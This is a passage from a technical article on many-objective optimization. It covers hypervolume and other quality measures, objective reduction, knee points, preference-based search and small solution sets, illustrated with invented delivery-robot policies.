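On OneJumpZeroJump, which has a gap of width k before the ends of each block, SMS-EMOA's expected time to cover the front is at most a multiple of μ·M·n^k evaluations, where μ is the population size, M the number of points on the front and n the number of bits. OneMinMax is the case k = 1, for which the bound with 40 bits and ten objectives is about 380 billion evaluations, a third of the number of possible strings. The bound shows that SMS-EMOA avoids NSGA-II's failure, but it doesn't guarantee a practical running time at that size. *Near-Tight Runtime Guarantees for Many-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms* (2024) proves further bounds for SMS-EMOA on four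 benchmarks under the same condition on population size.

Zheng and Doerr also examined two ways to speed up the search. Letting a random half of the population survive regardless of quality can help greatly with two objectives, but the speed-up is at most of order 2^k/μ. With 40 bits, ten objectives and k = 3, μ must be at least 3,125, while 2^k is 8. Occasionally flipping many bits at once helps, and the proved speed-up doesn't depend on the number of objectives.

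HypE, by Bader and Zitzler, uses random points to estimate how much volume the set would lose without each solution, rather than calculating it exactly. It also allows for several solutions being removed. Suppose two of four policies must be removed. Volume that only one policy covers is credited fully to that policy. Volume that two policies cover is lost only if both are removed. Once one of them has been removed, a random second removal has a 1/3 chance of being the other, and the two policies split this equally, so each is credited with a sixth of the volume. Volume that three policies cover isn't counted, because removing two policies can't lose it.

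HypE's estimates remain practical to compute with ten objectives, but they can miss small contributions. If only one solution covers a particular 0.01% of the sampled region, 10,000 random points will all miss that part 37% of the time.

### Measures based on a known front or on preferences

Inverted generational distance (IGD) is the average distance from each point in a sample of the true front to the nearest solution in the set, so lower values are better. This works for DTLZ, whose fronts have known formulas, but nobody knows the delivery robot's front in advance. Researchers can replace the true front with the best solutions from all the competing algorithms combined, but this favours whichever algorithm supplied most of them.

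Unlike hypervolume, IGD can rate a dominated set above the set that dominates it. Suppose the squares of ten maximized scores add up to 1 everywhere on the front, and the sample consists of the ten points with a score of 1 on one objective and 0 on the rest. A policy that scores 0.3 on everything dominates one that scores 0.1 on everything, but the better policy lies 1.14 from each sampled point and the worse one 0.95. A denser sample would help, but covering a nine-dimensional front densely takes an enormous number of points. A variant called IGD+ fixes the problem by counting only the objectives on which a solution falls short of the sampled point.

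R2 and expected utility need a distribution over preferences instead of a known front. R2 draws many weight vectors, finds the set's lowest Tchebycheff value for each, and averages the results. Expected utility, which researchers use in reinforcement learning, averages the utility of the best policy for each draw:

EU(S) = E_w[ max over π in S of u_w(J(π)) ]

Here u_w is the utility function of someone with preferences w, often the weighted sum w·J(π). A dominated set can't score better than the set that dominates it on either measure, as long as no one's utility falls when an objective's value rises. The number of draws needed for a given precision doesn't depend directly on m.

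If only speed and clearance count and all weights are equally likely, B alone gives an expected utility of 6.5, and adding A raises this to 7.14. If every operator gave clearance more than half the weight, A would add nothing, because B would always be the better choice. A policy that scored (7, 5) would also add nothing under any weighted sum, although neither A nor B dominates it, but it would raise the hypervolume from 51 to 53.

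When there are many objectives, a seemingly neutral distribution of weight vectors can give little probability to strong preferences. If all weight vectors are equally likely, a particular objective gets more than half the weight in 50% of draws with two objectives but only 0.2% with ten. With ten objectives, a policy for operators who care mainly about crossing safety would therefore hardly affect the average.

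### What a higher score establishes with ten objectives

The balanced policy and the ten specialists lie on the same flat front, and neither set dominates the other, so which set ranks higher can depend on the measure.

| Measure | Balanced policy | Ten specialists | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume, reference point at 0 | 0.35 | 0 | Balanced |
| Hypervolume, reference point at −0.1 | 1.00 | 1.59 | Specialists |
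| R2, all weights equally likely (lower is better) | 0.029 | 0.010 | Specialists |
| Expected utility, weighted sums, all weights equally likely | 0.90 | 0.99 | Specialists |
| Expected utility, operators who judge by the worst score | 0.90 | 0 | Balanced |

The specialists do well under weighted sums because an operator can pick the one that fails on whichever objective matters least. An operator who can't accept failure on any safety objective can't use any of the ten.

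"Method A found the better front" is true without qualification only if A's set dominates the other, which is rare with ten objectives. A higher hypervolume for A proves that the other set doesn't dominate A's, but that is very likely anyway with so many objectives. The claim is more useful if A has the higher hypervolume at every reference point a user might reasonably choose. *Fairness-Aware Performance Evaluation for Multi-Party Multi-Objective Optimization* found that the ranking of two fixed sets stayed the same across reference points, but cautions that this doesn't make the measure independent of the reference point.

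The lead must also exceed the sampling error. If each estimate has a confidence interval 0.005 wide, values of 0.350 and 0.353 don't show which set is better. Testing both sets on the same random points makes the comparison more precise, because the difference then depends only on points dominated by exactly one of the sets.

Higher expected utility for A's set supports the narrower claim that people whose preferences follow the assumed distribution would be better off with it on average. That claim is as meaningful with ten objectives as with two, but it depends on knowing what those people want.

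## Removing redundant objectives

Relaxed dominance, reference directions and hypervolume all become harder to use as the number of objectives grows. Objective reduction is meant to lower that number before or during the search. If ten measures of the delivery robot capture only three real trade-offs, the search could use three objectives and methods that work well with that many.

### Redundancy and correlation

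An objective is redundant for a set of solutions if dropping it leaves every dominance comparison between them unchanged. A weaker definition requires only that the same solutions remain Pareto optimal. *Objective Extraction for Many-Objective Optimization Problems* (Cheung, Gu and Liu, 2016) uses the weaker definition and calls the smallest subset of objectives that gives the same Pareto set "essential".

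Four policies are scored on speed, pedestrian clearance and crossing safety, all of which are maximized: A (9, 3, 4), B (6, 7, 5), C (5, 6, 8) and D (4, 2, 9). The policies rank A, B, C, D on speed and in the reverse order on crossing safety, so none dominates another even without clearance, which is therefore redundant. Clearance has a correlation of only −0.06 with speed and −0.24 with crossing safety, so an objective can be redundant without resembling any other.

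The reverse can happen too. Here are four new policies, again with scores to maximize.

| Policy | Speed | Clearance | Crossing safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| X | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Y | 3 | 9 | 8 |
| Z | 2 | 8 | 9 |

Clearance and crossing safety have a correlation of 0.95, but only clearance is redundant. Removing clearance leaves all four policies non-dominated, whereas removing crossing safety makes Y dominate Z, even though Z is the safest policy at crossings.

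An objective can be redundant because of how it is calculated. *Multiobjective Test Problems with Degenerate Pareto Fronts* (2018) gives a theorem that a third objective leaves the Pareto set unchanged if it is a non-decreasing function of the first two. A solution that dominates another on the first two objectives can't be worse on the third, and solutions that tie on the first two also tie on the third. For example, the sum of the first two objectives is redundant, even though its correlation with each is only 0.22 when they have equal variances and a correlation of −0.9 with each other. According to *Consequences of dropping nonessential objectives* (1999), a method for dropping "nonessential" objectives from problems with linear objectives dates from 1977.

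Dropping a redundant objective can still change a choice that depends on weights, because redundancy concerns only dominance. With equal weights on all three objectives, C ranks first among A, B, C and D, but when clearance is dropped, C ties with A and D.

### The smallest subset that preserves dominance

In *Dimensionality Reduction in Multiobjective Optimization with (Partial) Dominance Structure Preservation* (2006) and *Objective Reduction in Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization* (2009), Brockhoff and Zitzler developed a way to find redundant objectives from dominance comparisons.

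1. Take a sample of solutions and list every ordered pair (x, y) in which x is better than y on at least one objective.
2. For each pair, note all the objectives on which x is better.
3. Find the smallest set of objectives that includes at least one noted objective for every pair.

The new table has 12 ordered pairs. W beats X only on speed, and Z beats Y only on crossing safety, so both objectives must stay. Together they cover all 12 pairs, so clearance can be removed.

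Step 3 is a set-cover problem, which is NP-hard in general. With ten objectives, a computer can check all 1,023 non-empty subsets. With 50 objectives there are about 10^15, so a practical method might repeatedly add the objective that accounts for the most remaining pairs. This is fast but may keep more objectives than necessary.

Exact preservation is also very strict, since one pair of solutions out of thousands can force an objective to stay. The approximate version allows an error δ, meaning that if x is at least as good as y on every kept objective, x may be worse than y on a dropped objective by at most δ. Users can either fix δ and look for the smallest subset of objectives, or fix the number of objectives and look for the smallest δ. These are the errors for the new table.

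| Objectives kept | Smallest possible δ |
|---|---|
| Speed and crossing safety | 0 |
| Speed and clearance | 1 |
| Clearance and crossing safety | 7 |
| Clearance alone | 7 |
| Crossing safety alone | 7 |
| Speed alone | 8 |

If the crossing safety objective is kept, dropping the clearance objective loses nothing further. But δ compares losses on different objectives, so it makes sense only if a one-point difference matters about equally on each. In *Objective Reduction in Many-Objective Optimization*, Yuan, Ong and colleagues treat reduction as a multi-objective problem, which lets the user see how the error falls as more objectives are kept, before choosing how many to keep.

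### Principal components and corner solutions

In 2005, Deb and Saxena proposed a method based on correlations instead of dominance. It runs NSGA-II on all the objectives for many generations and calculates the correlations between objectives over the non-dominated solutions it finds. It then finds the principal components, the uncorrelated directions that account for the most variation. Each component gives every objective a coefficient, and objectives whose coefficients have opposite signs conflict along that direction. From the first component, the method keeps the objectives with the largest positive and largest negative coefficients. It adds objectives from further components until the components used so far account for a chosen share of the variation, such as 95%. It then repeats the process on the objectives it kept until it can remove no more.

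On the new table, the first component accounts for 97% of the variation. Its coefficients are 0.579 for speed, −0.578 for clearance and −0.575 for crossing safety. The rule therefore keeps speed and clearance, which is the wrong pair because Y then dominates Z. *Detection of Hidden Objectives and Interactive Objective Reduction* (2022) notes that linear principal component analysis isn't guaranteed to preserve dominance. Dominance depends only on the order of the scores, while correlation also depends on their spacing. For example, putting crossing safety on a logarithmic scale would change its correlations but not any dominance comparison.

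Correlation measures linear relationships, but many Pareto fronts are curved. *Non-linear Dimensionality Reduction Procedures for Certain Large-Dimensional Multi-objective Optimization Problems* (Saxena and Deb, 2007) introduced two nonlinear methods to address this. One replaces correlation with correntropy, a similarity measure that also captures nonlinear relationships. The other, maximum variance unfolding, flattens a curved front before principal component analysis by moving the solutions as far apart as possible while preserving the distances between neighbours. *Objective Reduction in Many-Objective Optimization* (Saxena, Duro and colleagues, 2013) later tested linear and nonlinear algorithms on problems with up to 50 objectives and two real-world problems.

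*A Pareto Corner Search Evolutionary Algorithm and Dimensionality Reduction in Many-Objective Optimization* (Singh, Isaacs and Ray, 2011) uses less computation by searching only the corners of the front. The algorithm looks for solutions that minimize either a single objective or all the objectives but one, which gives about 2m targets for m objectives, or 20 for ten. It then drops each objective in turn and checks how many corner solutions remain non-dominated. If nearly all of them do, the objective counts as redundant. The method can miss a conflict between objectives that occurs only in the middle of the front.

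### Tests with a known answer

The usual test problem is DTLZ5(I, M), a variant of DTLZ2 with M minimized objectives, only I of which are essential. The Pareto front of DTLZ5(2, 10) is a curve on which nine objectives are fixed multiples of cos(x₁π/2) and the tenth is sin(x₁π/2), so the tenth and any one of the others are enough to define the front.

The nine objectives rise and fall together only on the front, where the angles that determine their relative sizes are all 45°. Away from the front, each angle depends on its own position variable. At g = 0.83, the average for random solutions, the angles range from about 25° to 65°, so the nine objectives conflict with one another. A method that examines solutions too early will therefore keep too many objectives. This creates a circular problem for Deb and Saxena's approach, which needs NSGA-II to get close to the front with all ten objectives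 before it can identify which to drop.

Success on DTLZ5(I, M) is also limited evidence for other problems, because its redundant objectives are exact multiples of one another on the front, while objectives in applications are more likely to agree only approximately. Cheung and colleagues point out that researchers had usually judged reduction methods by the solutions an algorithm found afterwards, which depend on much more than the reduction. They proposed a direct measure and ten new test problems, and report that their own method was effective and robust in comparison with three others on these problems and on DTLZ5.

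### Combining objectives

Cheung and colleagues combine objectives instead of choosing among them. Each new objective is a weighted sum of the original ones, with weights that make the new objectives conflict as much as possible. They illustrate the advantage with a three-objective minimization problem whose front consists of three line segments, running from (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) to a common centre at (1/3, 1/3, 1/3).

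The front is one-dimensional, but none of its three objectives is redundant. If we drop the third, the solution (0, 0, 1) becomes (0, 0) and dominates the rest of the front. The solution (0, 0, 1.1), which was dominated before, now also looks optimal. Weighted sums avoid this second error if every weight is positive, because any solution that is Pareto optimal on the sums is then Pareto optimal on the original objectives. The same is true of the blended objectives of α-domination.

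Cheung and colleagues say that two combined objectives could ideally recover this whole front. All its points can remain non-dominated on two sums, but a front with three arms can't fit onto a single curve without overlapping. Some solutions with different trade-offs must therefore receive the same pair of combined scores, and a search that keeps one solution per pair would lose some of them.

### A learned mapping for reinforcement learning

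In *Reward Dimension Reduction for Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Park and Sung (2025) train policies using weighted sums of rewards, with positive weights. In reinforcement learning, a policy improves by trial and error and receives a reward after each action. Here, the reward is a vector with one component per objective. Their base algorithm, by Yang and colleagues, trains one neural network that takes a weight vector as input and chooses actions to suit those weights. With sixteen objectives, training has to cover an enormous range of weight vectors.

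Their mapping turns the m rewards r into k weighted averages, Ar, where A is a k × m matrix with positive entries and rows that each sum to 1. They prove that if a policy is optimal for some weighting of these averages, it is Pareto optimal on the original objectives.

If a policy is optimal for some weighting of the k averages, no other policy can dominate it on the original expected returns. Because every entry of A is positive, a dominating policy would have a higher expected return on all k averages, so the first policy couldn't be optimal for any weighting of them. The proof requires a linear mapping because a policy is judged by the expected sum of its rewards over time. Averaging the objectives before adding up the rewards gives the same result as averaging them afterward if the mapping is linear, but the results can differ if it is nonlinear.

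The theorem doesn't guarantee that the policies cover the front. A matrix whose entries were all 1/16 would satisfy it, but every average would be the same, and the search would have a single objective. Even a good matrix restricts the available trade-offs. If no row gives a certain objective more than 30% of its weight, no weighting of the averages can give that objective more than 30% either.

To retain as much information as possible, Park and Sung train a second network to reconstruct the original rewards from the averages. They adjust A and this network together, while the policy is still learning, to minimize the squared reconstruction error. A softmax function, which turns any list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, keeps A within its constraints.

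They tested the method on two simulations:

- **Traffic light:** the policy controls an intersection with sixteen incoming lanes. Each objective is the negative waiting time on one lane, and the mapping reduces them to four averages. The policy chooses one of four light phases every 20 seconds for 4,000 seconds.
- **Lunar lander:** the five objectives cover landing successfully, flight position and speed, the fuel used by the main and side engines, and time. The mapping reduces them to three.

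The experiments compared the method with the base algorithm on all the objectives and with three other reductions learned during training: principal component analysis, a version of it with non-negative weights, and an autoencoder (a neural network that compresses and reconstructs its input). Each result is an average over six of eight runs, excluding those with the highest and lowest hypervolume. All the measures use the original objectives.

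| Method | Traffic hypervolume (10^61) | Traffic sparsity (10^5) | Traffic expected utility (10^3) | Lander hypervolume (10^7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All objectives | 4.4 | 1,842 | −3.4 | 3.1 |
| Principal components | 0 | 3,837 | −35.1 | 3.2 |
| Autoencoder | 0.007 | 7,834 | −16.1 | 0 |
| Non-negative components | 19.4 | 34.2 | −4.4 | 1.7 |
| Park and Sung | 166.9 | 2.3 | −2.0 | 25.6 |

On the traffic problem, Park and Sung's method achieves a hypervolume 38 times that of the base algorithm. Much of this factor comes from multiplying sixteen dimensions, since an improvement of about 26% on each objective, measured from the reference point, would be enough to produce it. The factor falls to about 6 when the reference point moves from −10,000 to −20,000 on every objective, and to 1.8 at −40,000, though the method still leads at all three points.

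Sparsity adds up the squared gaps between neighbouring solutions on each objective, and Park and Sung treat lower values as better. But a cluster of nearly identical policies would also have low sparsity, so the measure means little without hypervolume. The lead in expected utility is less certain, because results varied by 2.9 between runs of the base algorithm and by 1.0 between runs of the new method.

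Removing the requirement that weights be positive reduced the traffic hypervolume to zero, and removing the requirement that rows sum to 1 reduced it to 46.8. Non-negative components probably did worse because the learned components became identical, leaving only one effective objective.

Reducing the sixteen objectives to two averages gave a hypervolume of about 140 in the same units, close to the result for four. This suggests that the lanes have little independent conflict. Each light phase serves a fixed group of lanes, so waiting times within a group tend to change together. The experiment is good evidence that the mapping helps in such cases, but it doesn't test sixteen objectives that conflict independently.

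The method also requires an operator who has weights for the sixteen lanes to translate them into weights for the four averages, and usually no exact translation exists. Park and Sung leave this problem to future work.

### Redundancy that holds only in the sample

All these methods infer redundancy from a sample, and Park and Sung suggest choosing the number of averages from data collected early in training. But early solutions can be misleading. In Ikeda and colleagues' example, two of the minimized objectives are x² and (x − 20)². When x is spread evenly from −50 to 50, their correlation is 0.54, so they seem compatible. Among the Pareto-optimal solutions, where x lies between 0 and 20, the correlation is −0.88. Dropping the second objective would reduce the range of trade-offs to the single point x = 0.

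Correlation can also vary along the front. On the three-armed front, the first two objectives have a correlation of 1 on the arm that leads to (0, 0, 1) and −1 on each of the other two arms. Their correlation over the whole front is −0.5, which doesn't match any of the arms.

When redundancy is judged by dominance comparisons, a small sample can make almost any objective look redundant, because so few solutions dominate one another when there are many objectives. In a sample without ties, an objective is necessary only if some solution would become dominated without it, which requires an ordered pair (x, y) in which x beats y on that objective alone. With m independent objectives, each ordered pair has a 1/2^m chance of meeting this condition.

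A sample of 100 solutions has 9,900 ordered pairs. With ten independent objectives, the dominance comparison depends on any given objective in about ten of these pairs, so the sample will almost certainly show that the objective is necessary. With twenty independent objectives, the expected number of such pairs is 0.009, so a given objective looks redundant more than 99% of the time. Dropping five of the twenty at random would leave every comparison in the sample unchanged at least 70% of the time, even though a large enough sample would show that each one matters.

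### Rare events and later checks

Rare events can make two safety measures look identical. Suppose the operator minimizes both near misses and a harm score that adds 1 for each near miss and 1,000 for each collision. Collisions can happen only when someone steps out from between parked cars, which occurs once in 20,000 deliveries. Half of the operator's 20 policies would fail to stop in that situation, but each policy is tested on only 1,000 deliveries.

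There is a 61% chance that the test includes no collision. If it includes none, the two measures have the same value for every policy, and their correlation is exactly 1. Methods based on dominance, correlation or reconstruction would then all treat the harm measure as redundant.

Suppose one policy has 20 near misses per 1,000 deliveries but can't stop in time, while another has 22 and always stops. The first policy's true expected harm is 70 per 1,000 deliveries, compared with 22 for the second, and it would cause about 50 collisions in a million deliveries. Without the harm measure, the first policy would look better because it has fewer near misses.

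More ordinary testing could help, but a policy needs about 60,000 deliveries for a 95% chance of encountering the situation even once. Staging the situation in a simulator would distinguish the two policies after a few trials. Learned mappings also need such trials in their training data, because ignoring a reward that is −1 on one step in 10,000 and zero otherwise adds only 0.0001 to the mean squared error. Park and Sung's matrix never gives an objective zero weight, but the weight can be close to zero.

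The operator can also keep measuring the objectives that the search no longer uses, to catch new policies that score badly on them. Clearance was redundant among policies A, B, C and D, but the search could later find a policy that scores 9.5 on speed, 0 on clearance and 9.5 on crossing safety. With clearance removed, this policy dominates all four, even though it would dominate none of them if clearance were included.

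Checking the final set can miss good solutions that the search has already discarded. Without clearance, A dominates a policy that scores (8, 9, 3), although that policy leaves far more room for pedestrians than any of the original four. After the optimization, the operator should restore each dropped objective and continue the search for a while from the final set. If this produces policies that are much better on the restored objective and only slightly worse on the others, the objective was not redundant.

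Continuing to measure the removed objectives on every new solution saves no evaluations, though the search still has fewer objectives to compare. This matters most when each evaluation takes a lot of time or money, as in *Many Objective Bayesian Optimization* (2021), whose algorithm uses a similarity measure to detect and remove redundant objectives during the search. Measuring the removed objectives on only some of the new solutions would save some evaluations but make rare failures even harder to detect.

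## Knee points, regions of interest and small sets of solutions

A search can keep all m objectives without covering the whole front if someone decides which part is worth finding. The shape of the front may suggest one. Otherwise, the operator has to state their preferences before or during the search.

### Two definitions of a knee

In *Finding knees in multi-objective optimization*, Branke, Deb and colleagues (2004) argue that the most interesting solutions are the knees, where a small improvement in one objective would cause a large deterioration in at least one other. They modified an evolutionary algorithm to concentrate on these regions. For two objectives, we can quantify their description by considering a move from a solution to each of its neighbours on the front. For each move, we divide the loss in one objective by the gain in the other. The smaller ratio is the solution's trade-off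 rate, and the knee is the solution with the highest rate.

Das (1999), in *On characterizing the "knee" of the Pareto curve based on Normal-Boundary Intersection*, instead defines the knee by distance, as the point that bulges farthest from the plane (a line when there are two objectives) through the extreme points, each of which is the best on one objective. The two definitions give different knees for these five invented robot policies, where higher scores are better.

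| Policy | Speed | Clearance | Trade-off rate | Distance from the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Q | 9 | 4 | 4 | 2.1 |
| R | 8 | 4.25 | 0.25 | 1.6 |
| S | 5 | 9 | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| T | 0 | 10 | 0.2 | 0 |

Moving from Q to P gains one point of speed and loses four of clearance, while moving from Q to R gains a quarter of a point of clearance and loses one of speed. In both cases the loss is four times the gain, so Q is the trade-off knee, while S is the distance knee.

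We calculate the trade-off rate only between neighbours, so it leaves out the move from Q to S, which gains five points of clearance and loses four of speed. S has the highest total score, so if we compared every pair of policies, it would be the only one from which every move loses more than it gains.

Distance from a plane is a linear function of the scores, so the farthest point, the distance knee, also optimizes a weighted sum. *A Theoretical and Algorithmic Characterization of Bulge Knees* (2015) examines this relationship. An operator who accepts the distance knee therefore accepts a set of weights that the extreme points determine.

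With three or more objectives, some of those weights can be negative. If the extreme points of a minimization problem are (0, 1, 10), (1, 0, 10) and (0.4, 0.4, 0), the distance is proportional to 0.8 − f₁ − f₂ + 0.02f₃. Maximizing this distance would favor worse values of the third objective.

In *Knee Point Identification Based on Trade-Off Utility*, Li, Nie and colleagues (2020) identified knees by comparing each solution's trade-off utility with that of its neighbours. Gupta, Pratihar and Deb (2025) built an angle-based and a utility-based knee measure into NSGA-II to design a robot's gait.

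### How rescaling moves the knee

If the operator scored speed out of five instead of ten, the trade-off rate would fall to 2 for Q and rise to 2.5 for S, so S would become the trade-off knee. The distance knee would still be S, because rescaling an axis multiplies every distance from the line by the same factor.

A nonlinear change can also move the distance knee. If the operator scored speed as its square divided by ten, the speed scores would be 10, 8.1, 6.4, 2.5 and 0, and Q would be farthest from the line. Fonseca and Fleming (1995) give a more extreme example in *An Overview of Evolutionary Algorithms in Multiobjective Optimization*. They raise two minimized objectives to the ninth power, which turns a front that curves away from the ideal point into one that bulges towards it. None of these changes affects which solutions dominate which.

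The distance knee also depends on finding the right extreme points. If the search hadn't found T, the line would run from P to S, and Q would be the knee. Herrmann-Wicklmayr and Flaßkamp point out in *Non-Extreme Individual Minima for Improved Pareto Front Sampling Efficiency and Decision-Making* that fronts are often extremely steep or flat near the best value of a single objective. A tiny further gain on that objective can then shift the extreme point a long way on another, which can make extreme points a poor basis for this calculation. With ten objectives, the search has to locate ten extreme points.

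### Aspiration levels

Knees can't reflect an operator's view that crossing safety matters more than speed, except through the choice of scale. Wierzbicki's method, from 1980, asks the operator for an aspiration level on each objective, meaning a value they would be content with. López, Coello Coello and colleagues (2013), in *An Alternative Preference Relation to Deal with Many-Objective Optimization Problems*, give its achievement function for minimized objectives f_i and aspiration levels a_i as

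s = max over i of λ_i(f_i − a_i) + ρ · Σ λ_i(f_i − a_i).

Lower values of s are better. The weights λ_i put the objectives on a common scale, and the term with the small constant ρ distinguishes between solutions whose largest shortfalls are equal. Unlike the Tchebycheff function, which measures distance from the ideal point, s can be negative, so the search keeps improving a solution after it has met every aspiration.

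Suppose the operator wants scores of at least 6 for speed, 6 for clearance and 7 for crossing safety. The original four policies score (9, 3, 4) for A, (6, 7, 5) for B, (5, 6, 8) for C and (4, 2, 9) for D. The largest shortfall is three points for A, two for B, one for C and four for D, so C ranks first when the objectives have equal weights.

López and colleagues use this function to define a region of interest, the set of solutions whose value of s is within δ of the best. Any solution inside the region beats any outside it. The search compares solutions inside the region by Pareto dominance and those outside it by s. With δ = 1.5 and a very small ρ, the region contains B and C, so the search can discard A and D even though no other solution dominates them.

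One study put a version of this rule into NSGA-II in place of Pareto dominance and tested it with 3 to 14 objectives. On DTLZ7 with 14 objectives, it reduced the average inverted generational distance from 38.0 to about 9.2. But the tests used the best values found so far as aspiration levels, aimed to approximate the whole front, and replaced dominance inside the region with another relation. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well the method serves an operator with particular preferences.

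### Goals and priorities

Fonseca and Fleming (1993), in *Genetic Algorithms for Multiobjective Optimization*, include goals in the comparison of solutions. They decide whether x is preferable to y by first comparing the two only on the objectives where x misses its goals.

- If x dominates y on those objectives, x is preferable, even if it is worse on goals it already meets.
- If they tie on all of those objectives, x is preferable if y misses any of the other goals or if x dominates y on the other objectives.
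- If x meets every goal, it is preferable to any solution that misses one, and to any solution that it dominates.

With goals of 6 for speed, 5 for clearance and 7 for crossing safety, policies B and C remain. B misses only the crossing goal and scores higher on it than A. C misses only the speed goal and is faster than D. If the operator lowers the speed goal to 5, C meets all three goals and is preferable to the other policies.

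The rule gives little help if the goals are too ambitious. When x misses all of them, the first comparison covers every objective and is just Pareto dominance, so an operator who asks for a ten on every objective gains nothing from setting goals. Wierzbicki's function still ranks the solutions in that case.

It is also easy to set goals that can seem modest individually but are hard to meet together. If half of all policies meet the goal for each of ten independent objectives, only one policy in 1,024 meets all ten.

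A decision maker can rank the objectives by priority instead of setting target values. Fourman's 1985 method, which Fonseca and Fleming describe in their overview, compares solutions on the most important objective first and on the next one only if they tie.

Aspiration levels and goals require only one number per objective, but with ten objectives each number is harder to choose, because what is attainable on one objective depends on the other nine. A region of interest usually has as many dimensions as the whole front, so a hundred solutions still cover it thinly, although they lie closer together than they would across the whole front.

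### Asking during the search

The main objection to all this is that people often can't state their preferences before they have seen the options. Someone who has never seen a trade-off between speed and crossing safety might settle for a score of 5 on one when an 8 would have barely worsened the other. Fonseca and Fleming agree that a person's preference function is often poorly known before optimization, so they make the person part of the search. The algorithm presents some solutions, the person adjusts the goals, and the algorithm uses the new goals for the next generation.

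They demonstrated this on the controller of a Pegasus gas turbine engine, with a population of 80 and four goals:

- reach 70% of the final change in output within 0.59 seconds
- settle to within 10% of the final change within 1.08 seconds
- overshoot by no more than 10%
- have an error of no more than 10% after four seconds

After 40 generations, the search had found a range of controllers that met all four goals. Tightening the error goal from 10% to 0.1% left a subset of those controllers, and 20 more generations filled in that part of the front. The example doesn't compare this approach with any other, but it shows how someone can start with loose requirements and tighten one after seeing what is possible.

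Fonseca and Fleming acknowledge that this demands more effort from the person. In return, it may need fewer evaluations than mapping the whole front first, and the person has fewer alternatives to compare at a time. The number of scores to read still grows with m. Twenty policies have 40 scores with two objectives and 200 with ten, and with ten objectives the operator may have to revise up to ten goals in each round.

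Interaction only partly answers the objection, because the operator learns only from the solutions the search has found. If the early policies all have poor clearance, the operator may conclude that improving it would require large sacrifices on other objectives, and so lower the clearance goal. The search may then never find the policies that would have changed their mind. Fonseca and Fleming store every non-dominated solution found, so the operator can return to an earlier one, but finding policies that no one has seen yet would require searching partly outside the current region.

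### A few solutions for many objectives

The methods so far lead towards one final choice, but some tasks can use several solutions at once. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Few for Many*, look for a small set of K solutions such that at least one member does well on each objective. For minimized objectives, they choose x⁽¹⁾, …, x⁽ᴷ⁾ to minimize

max over i of λ_i · (min over k of f_i(x⁽ᵏ⁾) − z\*_i).

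The inner minimum selects the best solution in the set for objective i, and the outer maximum selects the objective on which the set performs worst. This is the Tchebycheff function when K = 1, while K = m allows a separate solution for each objective. Lin and colleagues are interested in the cases in between, where the search must also determine which objectives should share a solution.

In the robot example, the objectives are each policy's shortfalls from ten, with equal weights and z\* at zero. The best single policies, B and C, each have a largest shortfall of 5. For A and C as a pair, the smaller of the two shortfalls is 1 on speed, 4 on clearance and 2 on crossing safety, so the pair's largest shortfall is 4.

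Lin and colleagues prove that at least one optimal set contains only Pareto-optimal solutions, since replacing a dominated member with a solution that dominates it can't make the set worse on any objective. If there is only one optimal set, all its members are Pareto optimal. Otherwise, an optimal set can contain poor solutions, because its value depends only on the objective with the largest shortfall. Suppose a fifth policy, E, scores (3, 1, 8), which is worse than D on all three objectives. The largest shortfall for B and E together is 4, on speed, and no other pair of the five policies has a smaller one. Replacing E with D leaves the largest shortfall at 4.

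Their smooth version avoids this by replacing the maximum of values y_i with μ · ln Σ exp(y_i/μ), and the minimum with −μ · ln Σ exp(−y_i/μ). Every objective and every solution then influences the result, and the function approaches the original as μ approaches zero. All members of an optimal set are at least weakly Pareto optimal, meaning that no solution beats them on every objective. They are fully Pareto optimal if every weight is positive or the optimal set is unique. These guarantees apply to an optimal set, which gradient descent may not find on problems with many local optima.

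The experiments used 128 or 1,024 randomly generated quadratic objectives of ten variables, each with a minimum of zero. The table gives the value on the worst-served objective, averaged over 50 runs. Ding and colleagues' sum-of-minimum method minimizes the average of the objectives' best values instead of the worst of them.

| Objectives | K | Random weighted sums | Sum-of-minimum | Set function | Smooth set function |
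|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 3 | 4.64 | 1.86 | 1.02 | 0.61 |
| 128 | 5 | 4.17 | 0.92 | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| 128 | 10 | 3.68 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 4.16 | 1.78 | 1.16 | 0.41 |
| 1,024 | 15 | 4.06 | 1.54 | 0.91 | 0.29 |

The smooth version had the lowest worst value in all 12 combinations of K and number of objectives. It also had a better average than the sum-of-minimum method in ten of them, even though that method optimizes the average directly. Lin and colleagues suggest that the sum-of-minimum method more often gets stuck with a poor assignment of objectives to solutions. On a regression task with small neural networks, the smooth version had the better average in five of 12 comparisons. The random weighted sums are a weak baseline because nothing makes those solutions complement one another.

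The running time hardly grows with the number of objectives. The smooth version took 58 seconds with 128 objectives and 63 seconds with 1,024. Another method for finding complementary solutions, which calculates a separate gradient for every objective and solution, took 5,500 seconds with 128 objectives and didn't finish in a reasonable time with 1,024.

This approach suits tasks in which each objective can use whichever solution serves it best. Lin and colleagues mention producing a few versions of an advertisement for many audiences and training a few models to handle many tasks. Each reader sees only one version of the advertisement, so the others can be bad for that reader.

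The delivery robot is different because every delivery needs speed, clearance and crossing safety together. The best scores across A and C are good, but the robot can follow only one policy at a time, and when it follows A, the crossing score is still 4. With ten objectives, any two of the specialists from the hypervolume example would score perfectly under the set function, although each fails completely on one objective. The robot could switch between policies, for example by using C near crossings, but the operator would then have to judge the policies and the switching rule as a single combined policy on all ten objectives.

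## Whether the number of objectives or the structure of the problem makes it hard

Relaxed dominance, reference directions and objective reduction are all based on the idea that having many objectives makes a problem hard. Some researchers dispute this and attribute the best-known failures to features of the test problems.

The case for blaming the number of objectives is that, ties aside, adding one never increases the number of pairs of solutions that dominance can rank, and usually reduces it, whatever the problem. Allmendinger and colleagues note that positive correlation between objectives makes dominance more likely. Such correlation slows the loss but can't reverse it.

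The case for blaming structure is that a search can work even when dominance doesn't settle most comparisons, as long as it has a reasonable chance of finding improvements. That chance depends on how the objectives change when a solution changes. On this view, NSGA-II has a poor reputation because researchers kept testing it on a few artificial problems with large regions of dominance-resistant solutions.

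### Knapsack problems with independent and correlated objectives

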